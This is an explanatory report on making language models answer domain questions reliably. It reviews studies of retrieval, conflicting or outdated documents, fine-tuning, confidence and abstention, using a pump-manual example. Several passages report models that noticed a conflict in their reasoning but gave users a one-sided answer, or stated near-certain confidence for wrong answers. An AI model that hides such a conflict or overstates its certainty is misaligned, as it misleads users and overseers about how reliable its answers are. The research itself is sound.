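| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Google's gemma-4-31b did not open a page in any of its 14 failures, and it made no mistakes when the page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B accepted far more false claims with search results than with no evidence. Old snippets may have misled it, since for 70% of the sports facts, a snippet in the search results named the former club. It is better for the software to open the most promising pages and put their text in the prompt than to leave the choice to the model.

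Repeating the question after each page also helped somewhat. Walters and colleagues tried this on 157 failed attempts to find the outdated line in a list of facts, and 41 succeeded on the rerun. They reran only failures, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers the change might make wrong.

Some failures remained even when the page was in the prompt. To investigate, Walters and colleagues gave three open models a list of facts about an athlete, one of which named the old club, and asked for the current club. They did this with and without the athlete's up-to-date Wikipedia page. At each layer, they converted the model's unfinished representation into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. They could then measure how much the page changed each club's score:

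$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \text{score}(\text{new club} \mid \text{page}) - \text{score}(\text{new club} \mid \text{no page})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{old}} = \text{score}(\text{old club} \mid \text{page}) - \text{score}(\text{old club} \mid \text{no page})$$

When Qwen3-8B answered with the new club, the page had raised that club's score in the upper layers by an average of 9.5 and lowered the old club's by 7.4. When it answered with the old club, the page had raised the new club's score by only 3.4 and lowered the old club's by only 2.4. In these failures, the new club usually ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The same reversal occurred in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club rose first and stayed ahead.

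The page influenced the models even when they failed, but not enough to displace the old answer. Walters and colleagues did not intervene in the models' layers, so they describe the conflict between the two answers without establishing what determines which one a model gives. The prompt also mentioned the old club, so the model's memory was not the only source of the old answer. A similar problem could arise with a private manual if a user's question mentions an outdated value.

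### The document is wrong or out of date

A document supplied to a model can be wrong. If the model has learned a different answer, this creates a knowledge conflict. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on such conflicts, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. The researchers altered the answer in the supplied passage, for example by multiplying a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10.

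When given a passage with a wrong answer to a question they could answer correctly without it, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 60.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 62.6% of the time. The paper's headline figure of over 60% therefore applies to two of the six models. Claude Opus was the most resistant, at 31.3%. Models were less likely to follow a passage if they were confident in their own answer or if the passage's value was far from the truth, so they are more likely to repeat a misprint of 62 for 59 than a misprint of 590.

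Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still accept plausible errors from documents. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They took 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that every model usually answered correctly, and had a language model write a document arguing for the most plausible wrong answer to each. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's answer in most cases, and only about a third of replies mentioned a conflict. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted most often. Because these documents argued for errors chosen to be plausible, the results don't show whether models have improved since *ClashEval*.

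Most often, a model adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the conflict. Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict but still adopted the wrong answer. Gemini and the two open models mentioned conflicts more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so an operator who logs the reasoning may find warnings that users never saw.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the false document. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which readers are also least likely to notice. The models had no system prompt, and an instruction to report conflicts might have led them to flag more errors.

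Such instructions can reduce accuracy, however. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested AI agents, which can search and use other tools over many steps. The agents' accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower with contradictory passages than with consistent ones. For an agent built on GPT-5, it fell from 58.4% to 3.2%. If one of the passages was right, picking one at random should score higher than 3.2%, so the strict marking may have penalised replies that reported both answers. Some agents noticed a conflict early on but gave a wrong final answer that didn't mention it. Telling agents to acknowledge uncertainty often made them do so more, but tended to reduce their accuracy.

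Success rates also vary by type of task. In *KC-Bench* (2026), another test of agents given conflicting information, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 80% of personal-assistant tasks but only 7% of tasks in the Region category.

If an archive holds several editions, their order and number can also affect the answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models were less likely to change their answer when the documents confirming it came first. In some cases, paraphrases of one document influenced smaller models more than distinct documents did. Ten near-copies of an old manual might therefore outweigh one copy of the current edition. The safest fix is to remove superseded editions from the search and label each remaining passage with its date and edition.

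### Why one rule cannot handle both good and bad documents

A model that always follows its documents will correct its own mistakes but repeat theirs. A model that always sticks to its memory will resist bad documents but ignore good ones. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show why no fixed rule can avoid this trade-off. If $\pi$ is the share of supplied answers that are right, the net score of any fixed rule is

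$$S(\pi) = \pi S_{\text{right}} + (1-\pi) S_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $S_{\text{right}}$ and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ are its scores with right and wrong documents. Pham Van and Tran measured these scores by giving models right and wrong versions of the same facts. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the documents scored between 64 and 72 when the documents were right, and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong.

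A method in the middle of those ranges would score 68 when the documents are right and −65 when they are wrong. Its net score would be about 61 in an archive where 95% of the documents are right, and about 2 in an archive where only half are. The same model scored about −1 without documents, so following them would help a lot in the first archive and very little in the second.

When the document and the model disagree, how far to trust each also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose the model's own answer is right with probability $m$ and the two sources make errors independently. Then the odds that the document is the right one are roughly

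$$\frac{P(\text{document right, model wrong})}{P(\text{model right, document wrong})} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{(1-\pi)m}$$

When an official manual that is right 95% of the time disagrees with a model that is right 35% of the time, the odds are about 35 to 1 in favour of the manual. When forum posts that are right half the time disagree with a model that is right 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the model.

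A method called AdaCAD pushes a model's answer further towards a document when the document changes the model's predictions more, but the size of that change doesn't show whether the document is right. Pham Van and Tran found that, with wrong documents, AdaCAD pushed equally hard whether or not the model's own answer was right. In 267 cases where a Llama model knew the answer and the document was wrong, the model answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt.

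The paper's own system has the model write down relevant facts it knows, estimates how reliable each is, and lets the operator set $\pi$. With the Qwen model, the system's overall net score was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. On *ClashEval*, it beat two other methods by 12 and 26 points.

The gains disappeared when the model lacked the relevant knowledge, as will usually be the case with a private manual. A model that has never learned the correct torque cannot detect an error in the manual's figure. It should therefore follow the manual, and the company should focus on keeping the manual correct. An expert could estimate $\pi$ reasonably well by checking a random sample of passages.

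### The model misreads the text

Sometimes the log contains the right passage, from the current edition, and the answer is still wrong, for example because the model copied 53 from the pump table instead of 59. In Joren and colleagues' small labelled set, models answered 3% to 25% of questions wrongly even when the passages contained enough information. Some of these errors occurred because the models failed to combine facts or do arithmetic. In other cases, the source didn't match the reference answer, so the model may have read it correctly.

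Errors of nuance are harder to spot than wrong numbers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American research organisation, asked AI systems to judge claims about RAND's own reports. The systems had to choose among six categories rather than just true or false, distinguishing, for example, partly inaccurate claims from unsupported ones. Their accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

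*The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a ChatGPT-written summary of the RAND report from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, adds details that are less certain than RAND's own figures. Accuracy reportedly rose to between 75% and 80% when the six categories were reduced to two. In one example, a claim listed several signs of stress among teachers and described every increase as statistically significant. A system classed the whole claim as true, although the source did not report the increase in difficulty coping as significant.

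Choosing among six categories is harder than finding a fact, so the 48% to 54% is not an error rate for ordinary answers. Abdurahaman and colleagues also tested basic configurations and suggest trying newer reasoning models. Still, losing a qualifier could damage a pump, for example if a model presents a maximum torque as a recommended one.

Asking the model to quote the full row, with its headings, units and conditions, makes these errors easier to catch. Testing each skill separately also helps show which one is failing. *LIT-RAGBench* does this for table reading, combining passages, reasoning, logic and abstention, and a company can write a few questions of each type from its own manuals.

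### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Changing one thing and asking again can confirm most of these faults. Answers can vary by chance, so each check is worth repeating several times.

| Symptom in the log | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No returned passage contains the answer | The search missed it, or the collection lacks it | Look for the answer in the collection by hand |
| The reply gives a value that is in none of the passages | The passages were insufficient and the model filled the gap | Ask without documents and see whether the same value appears |
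| The value belongs to a similar product | Another passage distracted the model | Remove that passage and ask again |
| The reply cites a page the model never opened | The model relied on a snippet or its memory | Put the full page in the prompt |
| The right passage is deep in a long prompt, and the reply ignores it | The model did not use that part of the prompt | Supply the passage alone, then in different positions |
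| The reply matches its source but not the current manual | The document is wrong or superseded | Compare the edition and value with the official copy |
| The reasoning mentions a conflict, but the reply does not | The model chose a side without telling the user | Compare the conflicting sources and ask the model to report both |
| The right passage is there, but the row, unit or qualifier is wrong | The model misread the text | Rewrite the row as a plain sentence and ask again |

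## Choosing how to give a model domain knowledge

A company that wants a model to answer questions about its pumps can put a whole manual in the prompt, use a retriever to select pages, or let the model run its own searches. It can also fine-tune a model on the manuals, or pay for a larger model that may already contain more of the relevant knowledge. These options differ in reliability, cost, and how easily people can update the information and check the answers.

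### A 140-page rulebook, whole or in pieces

DesignQA is a set of 1,449 questions about the rules of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design and build a racing car. The rulebook has 140 pages, or about 70,000 tokens. Some questions ask for the exact text of a rule, or for the numbers of all the rules about a part such as the suspension. Others include a drawing or chart and ask, for example, whether a design complies with a rule.

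In the benchmark's original tests, GPT-4o received either the whole rulebook or the 12 to 15 pieces of text, each about 250 tokens long, that an embedding search ranked highest. *MCERF* (Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests a retriever that works on images of the pages. The retriever divides each page into small patches, embeds each patch, and compares the words of the question with the patches. This preserves the layout of headings, tables and rule numbers, which is lost when software extracts only the text.

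The table shows scores out of 1 for each type of question, with a simple average in the last row:

| Task | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-4o, text pieces | GPT-4o, page images | GPT-5-mini, page images | GPT-5-mini, no rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote a rule | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| List all relevant rules | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Name a highlighted part | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
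| Say whether a part is visible | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Check a dimension | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Check performance | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

GPT-4o did best when given the whole rulebook. The advantage was largest when it had to quote a rule, probably because embedding search matches text by meaning and a rule number such as V.1.2 carries little meaning. Adding a keyword search to the page images raised GPT-5-mini's score on the rule-quoting task from 0.93 to 0.95.

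A stronger model helped much more when retrieval was good. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini raised the average from 0.64 to 0.75 with page images, but only from 0.54 to 0.56 with text pieces. So a team whose search often misses the right page should fix the search before paying for a better model.

Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues report a higher average of 0.793 for their system, but that figure combines the best of several versions on each task. When they had a model choose a method for each question, the average was about 0.70, below that of the simplest GPT-5-mini version. They also did not give GPT-5-mini the whole rulebook, so their results don't show that retrieval beats the full document for that model. Most scores on the performance-checking task are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the task has only 16 questions and that one answer can move the score by about six points.

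Including the whole rulebook cost up to 25 times as much per question as including only the retrieved pieces. But retrieval can be expensive too. One version answered each question five times and combined the results. This took nearly 100,000 tokens per question, more than the whole rulebook, and did not consistently improve the answers.

For a single manual, supplying the whole document is therefore a sensible starting point, at least until the number of questions makes it too expensive. Answers may still be incomplete. Even with the full rulebook, GPT-4o scored only 0.42 at listing all the relevant rules, although strict marking explains part of this. A model could lose credit for listing rules F.11.2.1.a, b and c if the reference answer listed only F.11.2.1.

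### Deciding which source has authority

When a system draws on several sources, someone has to decide which one to trust for each kind of fact. Fu and Gabriel (2026), in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*, describe how they did this for an assistant that helps engineers at two gas power plants find the conditions that can cause a trip, or emergency shutdown. Plant rules don't allow the data to leave the site, so the model has to run on a local server. This rules out cloud-only models, however much domain knowledge they have.

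Fu and Gabriel began with a 6,979-page PDF of control diagrams, because engineers routinely exchanged them that way. They had a model read images of the pages and extract the connections between signals. Results for single pages looked plausible, but across the whole document only 51% of the extracted connections and 36% of the equations were correct. The model could not follow connections from one page to the next, and some printed labels differed from the names used inside the control system.

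The plant's control engineers then said that the software used to write the control logic could export it as a table. A program turned one controller's table into a graph of its signals and connections in under 10 seconds. The image model had taken 3.1 hours on four high-end processors and cost about $124. A maintenance team should likewise check whether its torque values are in a database before trying to extract them from PDF manuals.

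The finished system gives each source a separate role:

- **The exported table** determines how signals connect. After a configuration change, software rebuilds the graph from a new export, so it never mixes old and new versions.
- **Recorded measurements** determine what happened in a particular event.
- **The language model** interprets the question and explains the evidence, but cannot change the graph that the user sees.

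Fu and Gabriel tested this division on a trip from October 2025. The graph showed that the alarm could occur when a valve's position did not match its command. The measurements showed such a mismatch, as the command fell from 100 to 40 while the valve stayed near 97.

If a name is ambiguous, the system asks the user which item they mean. Ambiguity arises easily in control logic, where the name RUNG_1 appears in more than 150 places. The system also declines questions it has no suitable search for.

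The model can still add guesses when it explains the evidence. In one published answer, it calls the signal L14HT a high-temperature condition and describes TNK14HR1 as one of several tank level and pressure indicators. It probably inferred both meanings from the letters. In the standard numbering of electrical devices, 14 is the number for an underspeed device, so both signals more likely concern the turbine's speed.

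### Letting the model run the search

An earlier version of the power-plant assistant let the model choose its own searches and decide when to stop. In the final version, the software identifies which of eight types of question the user is asking and runs a fixed search for that type. Fu and Gabriel compared the two on 40 questions, asked three times each, with the same model and graph:

| Measure | Model plans the search | Fixed search |
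|---|---|---|
| Average correctness score | 85% | 94% |
| Median time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Overlap between items retrieved in repeated runs | 61% | 100% |

The model occasionally answered without searching, just as GPT-5.6 Luna often answered from search results without opening a page. The test favours the fixed searches because Fu and Gabriel wrote the questions from templates that matched those searches. All the questions also concerned signals near one alarm, and a language model graded the answers.

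Fixed searches are still better when a company knows what people will ask. If a torque question leaves out a detail such as the thread condition, software can prompt the user for it and then look up the matching row. Letting the model run its own searches makes more sense for questions such as why a bolt failed, where each search depends on the results of the last.

### Why fine-tuning teaches style more easily than facts

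Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, often teaches a manual's style more easily than its contents. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about roughly 2% of the Formula SAE rules. With page images in the prompt, fine-tuning raised its score for quoting rules from 0.61 to 0.86. The training could not have taught it the other 98% of the rules, so it must have learned mainly to copy the requested rule exactly and add nothing.

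Style is easier for a model to learn than individual facts because every training example shows it. A thousand answers in the same format all push the weights in a similar direction, but only one of them may contain the torque for a particular bolt.

Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, saw this difference when they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, on documentation for a software library. The dataset had 1,260 question-and-answer pairs. The model's answers were longer than the reference answers, averaging 86 words compared with 48, and used more of the library's technical terms. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but those questions closely resembled the training questions.

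They then tested 39 functions and settings from the library. The model correctly described 20 of the 23 whose names indicated their purpose, such as `cancel_job`, but only 3 of the 16 with less informative names, such as `improve`. When given descriptions of those three, it couldn't name any of them.

The fine-tuned model could name nine of the functions with informative names. But when it had to pick each of those nine from five similar names, it was right only once, which is no better than guessing. The researchers did not run these tests before fine-tuning, so the model may have guessed even some of its correct descriptions from the functions' names. The model is old and the training set is small, but many companies have training sets of about this size.

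### How new facts can damage old ones

Fine-tuning on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the model each question many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

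The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions followed a simple formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known training facts the model had learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. Suppose half of the training facts are known and half unknown. If the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once it has learned the unknown half too, the predicted accuracy falls to about 36.4%.

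In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on unknown facts. When they stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6% of test questions about facts it could reliably recall before fine-tuning. When they continued until it had learned every training example, that figure dropped to 55.8%. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few of the new facts.

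Later work supports this. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled studies that found more hallucination, in both short and long answers, after fine-tuning on facts the model didn't already know. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that a newly learned answer can become more likely even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned a torque value for a new pump might give the same value for an old one.

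Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated the cause by teaching models made-up facts. When the facts were about places with realistic names, the models began to make mistakes about real places. Learning that the fictional city of Bergadena is in Greece, for example, led to errors about Milan. When the names were random codes, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The errors therefore seem to come from new facts overlapping with similar old ones, rather than from the model running out of capacity. Training on pump manuals may be especially likely to cause such errors, because neighbouring pump models have similar names and nearly identical tables.

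### Evidence that fine-tuning can teach facts

Kaplan and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of this forgetting, called self-distillation:

1. Train the model briefly on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the model.
3. Train the model on old and new facts together, with a penalty when its predictions move away from those of the frozen copy.

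They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts. The last column shows its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training set:

| Method | New facts | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | About 91% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
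| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | Not taught | 95.8% |

A small model can therefore learn thousands of new facts with limited damage. But Kaplan and colleagues tested the model on the new facts with the same questions they had used in training, so the results don't show whether it could use a fact to answer a different kind of question, which Porwal and colleagues' model failed to do. Training only the attention layers is useful for a company that wants to teach a model a style without teaching it new facts.

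Yasuno (2026), in *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs*, reports a case in which fine-tuning beat retrieval. The questions were about Japan's technical standards for rivers and sediment control, which cover structures such as levees and dams. Yasuno built a graph of 200 items from the standards and the 268 relations between them, then had a language model write 715 training questions and answers from those relations. Fine-tuning on this synthetic text took under half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Another language model graded the answers to 100 test questions from 0 to 3:

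| System | Average grade | Average time | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-billion-weight model alone | 2.29 | 42.2 seconds | 2,349 characters |
| Same model with text retrieved from the graph | 2.62 | 31.1 seconds | 2,452 characters |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model | 2.92 | 14.2 seconds | 284 characters |

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce short, fast answers that suit a field, but weaker evidence that the fine-tuned model had better knowledge of the standards. Yasuno did not test the 8-billion-weight model before fine-tuning, so the gain from training is unknown. The retrieval system also never received the text of the standards, only up to 2,000 characters from the graph, whose items were mostly headings and other parts of the documents' structure.

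The grading may also have favoured the fine-tuned model. The grader had no reference answers, and its instructions gave full marks to accurate answers that correctly cited details such as the names of standards and chapter numbers. About half of the training pairs covered which chapters, sections and items the standards contain. A grader without the standards could easily mistake a confident reference to a chapter for a correct one.

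The larger model without any help did better than the fine-tuned one on three questions that each had a single numerical answer, such as a rainfall coefficient. Three questions are weak evidence, but a question about a torque limit also needs a single correct number. A fairer comparison would give one model the relevant pages of the standards, fine-tune a copy of it, and have engineers grade both models' answers against the official text.

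More synthetic text might teach facts better, since repetition in training helped the *NanoKnow* models. A company could have a model restate every value in a manual in many ways and train on the results. The company would have to check the restatements for errors and repeat the work for each new edition, and a mechanic would still have no page to check the answer against.

### How much a model should remember

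Researchers also disagree about how much factual knowledge a model needs if it can look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs knowledge to search well, because it has to understand the context and acronyms in a question before it can write a useful search. For example, if a mechanic asks about the pump's MTX frame, a model that knows Goulds renamed it MTi can search for both names, while one that doesn't may find only the old manual.

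Jackson and colleagues support their argument with an example from a chat application. Their benchmark cannot test the argument because it gives models no tools. They also suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which know less but guess less often, may be especially suitable for systems with tools. A model that knows less can therefore still be useful if it recognises when it needs to search.

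Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tested the opposite idea, that a model might use evidence better if it remembered less. They trained pairs of small models on the same text, but for one model in each pair they replaced names with labels, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became "Person74 was born in". They left numbers and dates unchanged. When someone asks a model trained on labels a question, software replaces the names in the question and documents in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

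These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, from memory | 24.7% | 1.1% |
| Natural Questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Natural Questions, with an optional search tool | 38.2 | 44.9 |
| How often it used the tool | 41% | 56% |
| Unsupported answers with the tool | 21.5% | 13.2% |

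The model trained without names could recall almost nothing, but it used retrieved passages better. Most of this advantage seems to come from handling poor evidence. In another test, a model trained without names scored 92.0 when the context was complete, compared with 91.2 for a model trained with them. When the context included irrelevant or misleading sentences, the scores were 82.6 and 78.5. Other ways of altering the training text helped much less. Swapping names at random, for example, raised the retrieval score on Natural Questions only from 35.7 to 38.1.

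These results are evidence against the claim that a model needs to remember many facts about named things to search well. They don't show that it can search well without technical vocabulary, because the training text kept its ordinary words. The search tool also covered only Wikipedia. The researchers fine-tuned every model on training questions from each benchmark, and they didn't test whether a model could find the right manual from an outdated frame name.

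Size is a bigger limitation, since the largest models had 3 billion weights and none trained on more than 20 billion tokens. Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the effect would persist with trillions of tokens. On general language tests, the standard version of Llama-3.2-1B, which had much more training, averaged 68.5. Their own versions averaged 65.8 without names and 64.4 with them. At this size, more ordinary training improved general language skills more than removing names did.

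Continuing to train an ordinary model on text without names may also offer a compromise. When Cohen and colleagues did this, the model's average score with supplied evidence rose from 43.1 to 46.8, while its score from memory fell only from 34.1 to 28.5. The evidence scores in this experiment don't match the averages implied by the paper's main results, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

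The two arguments are easier to reconcile if a model needs to know a field's concepts and vocabulary but can look up exact values. Remembered values can still help a model notice an error in a document, but rarely when that document is a private manual. A company can cheaply supply missing vocabulary by adding a list of old names, new names and abbreviations to the search system.

### Comparing the options

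A larger model is the easiest option to try, but its extra knowledge is hard to rely on because it may still guess when it should abstain. For exact values, a company should usually start with documents or structured data, then pay for a stronger model if tests show that the current one misreads them. The company can also combine methods, for example by fine-tuning a model to answer in a fixed format while a retriever supplies the facts.

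| Option | Reliability | Updating | Checking | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document in the prompt | High if the document fits and the model reads it well | Replace the file | Easy if the answer cites a page | High per question, little to build | One or a few manuals |
| Retrieval from a collection | Depends mainly on finding the right page | Replace the file and index it again | Easy if the answer cites the passage | Low per question if the design is simple | A large archive |
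| Fixed searches on structured data | High for the types of question they cover | Import a new export | Easy, because users can see the retrieved records | Low per question, more to build | Exact values and predictable questions |
| Search tool run by the model | Varies with what the model searches for and opens | Automatic if the sources are current | Possible if the system logs each search and page | High and hard to predict | Open-ended questions |
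| Fine-tuning on domain text | Good for style, uncertain for facts | Train again | Hard, because there is no source page | Training for each edition, but cheap answers | A fixed format or house style |
| Larger model with more knowledge | Better on public facts, poor on private or rare ones | Wait for a new model | Hard without documents | Higher per question, nothing to build | General explanations, or better reading of supplied documents |

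## Deciding when a model may answer from memory

A mechanic may ask what a centrifugal pump does, then ask what torque its casing bolts need. For each question, a system can answer from memory, look the answer up or decline. The best choice depends on how likely each answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### When answering beats declining

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and an abstention scores 0. If an answer from memory has a probability $p$ of being right, its average score is

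$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and so better than declining, only when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty, as in tests that count only right answers, the threshold is zero. It rises to 50% when the penalty $k$ is 1, 80% when $k$ is 4 and 90% when $k$ is 9. Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, choosing a threshold $t$ and setting the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. They propose that test instructions state both. They pair a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

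A company can choose $k$ by measuring the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one in the same unit. If a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes forty on average, $k$ is 4. If a wrong torque value could crack a casing, $k$ might be in the hundreds and the threshold above 99%. Few companies could test enough questions to show that a model meets that threshold.

### Adding the option to look it up

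If looking answers up gives a right answer with probability $r$ and a wrong one with probability $w$, at a cost of $c$ per question, its average score is

$$L = r - kw - c$$

When $L$ is above zero, memory is the best choice only if

$$p > \frac{k + L}{1+k}$$

In the invented 200-question test, retrieval answered 77.5% of questions correctly and 14% incorrectly. With a wrong-answer penalty of $k = 4$ and a penalty of 0.02 per search, retrieval's expected score $L$ is 0.775 − 0.56 − 0.02 = 0.195. Answering from memory is then better only when the probability of being right is above 4.195/5, or about 84%.

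Better retrieval raises the threshold. When the same model had the right page, it answered 92% of questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, which would raise $L$ to 0.70 and the threshold to 94%. A higher penalty can make searching worse than declining, which happens with the original retrieval results once $k$ exceeds about 5.4. The system should then pass the question to a person or show the page without an answer.

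### Why one average is not enough

The 84% threshold holds only if search is equally reliable for every question. But a model tends to be more confident about well-known facts, which may also be easier to find. The maintenance team should therefore sort its questions into bands by the model's confidence and compare the reliability of memory and search within each band.

This table divides the invented 200 questions that way. The scores are averages per question with $k = 4$, and the look-up scores include the cost of 0.02:

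| Confidence from memory | Questions | Memory: right / wrong | Look-up: right / wrong | Memory score | Look-up score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 50 | 45 / 5 | 47 / 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 70–89% | 50 | 17 / 33 | 41 / 5 | −2.30 | 0.40 |
| Below 70% | 60 | 8 / 52 | 43 / 10 | −3.33 | 0.03 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 / 0 | 24 / 12 | 0 | −0.62 |

In the top band, the model answers 90% of questions correctly from memory. Because this is above 84%, the average rule would let it answer from memory, but looking up the answers scores 0.34 points more per question. The average rule would also send the last 40 questions to the search system, although declining them would score better.

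Looking up every question scores 0.195 per question. Following the average rule lowers the score to 0.11, while making the best choice in each band raises it to 0.32. Most of that improvement comes from declining to answer questions in the last band, and none comes from using memory.

Real bands need more questions than this. With 50 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true figure could easily be below 84%. A margin of 3 points requires about 380 questions in that band alone. As with a judge's revised instructions, the team should test its final rule on new questions.

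### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions and state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

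$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence would score about 0.19. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367.

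The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Only a quarter of the questions tested recall of a text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The others covered mathematics, physical reasoning and facts that the model could not have known.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on 41 questions about invented financial documents, with three attempts at each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to search the full collection, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers. Its stated confidence in those 118 averaged 98%, but only 81% were right, which makes answering barely better than declining when $k = 4$.

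Claude Fable 5's stated confidence was more useful. In the same condition, it was right 89% of the time when it stated at least 90% confidence, and 65% of the time when it stated 80–89%. The 65% comes from only 26 answers.

These results come from questions about supplied documents, so they may not apply to answers from memory. The automatic grader also rejected some right answers because of their format, which made the models look more overconfident than they were. Even so, a system shouldn't treat a model's stated confidence of 98% as a 98% chance of being right without checking it against test results.

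The confidence stated by smaller models can be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion to 9 billion weights gave close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. Rewording the request may not help much, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

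### Comparing repeated answers

A system can also ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this after grouping answers that mean the same thing. If a share $q_j$ of the answers falls in group $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$$

If all ten replies are "59 pound-feet", the entropy is 0. If seven are 59 and three are 53, it is 0.61, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. In tests of an old model with 7 billion weights, reported in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), a randomly chosen right answer had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

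A model can also give consistent answers because it repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question per run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often, and was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases.

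Error rates on GPQA don't apply directly to recall, because GPQA mostly tests reasoning. Asking a model the same question several times may catch an invented fact, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but it is less likely to catch a wrong torque value that the model consistently takes from a similar pump.

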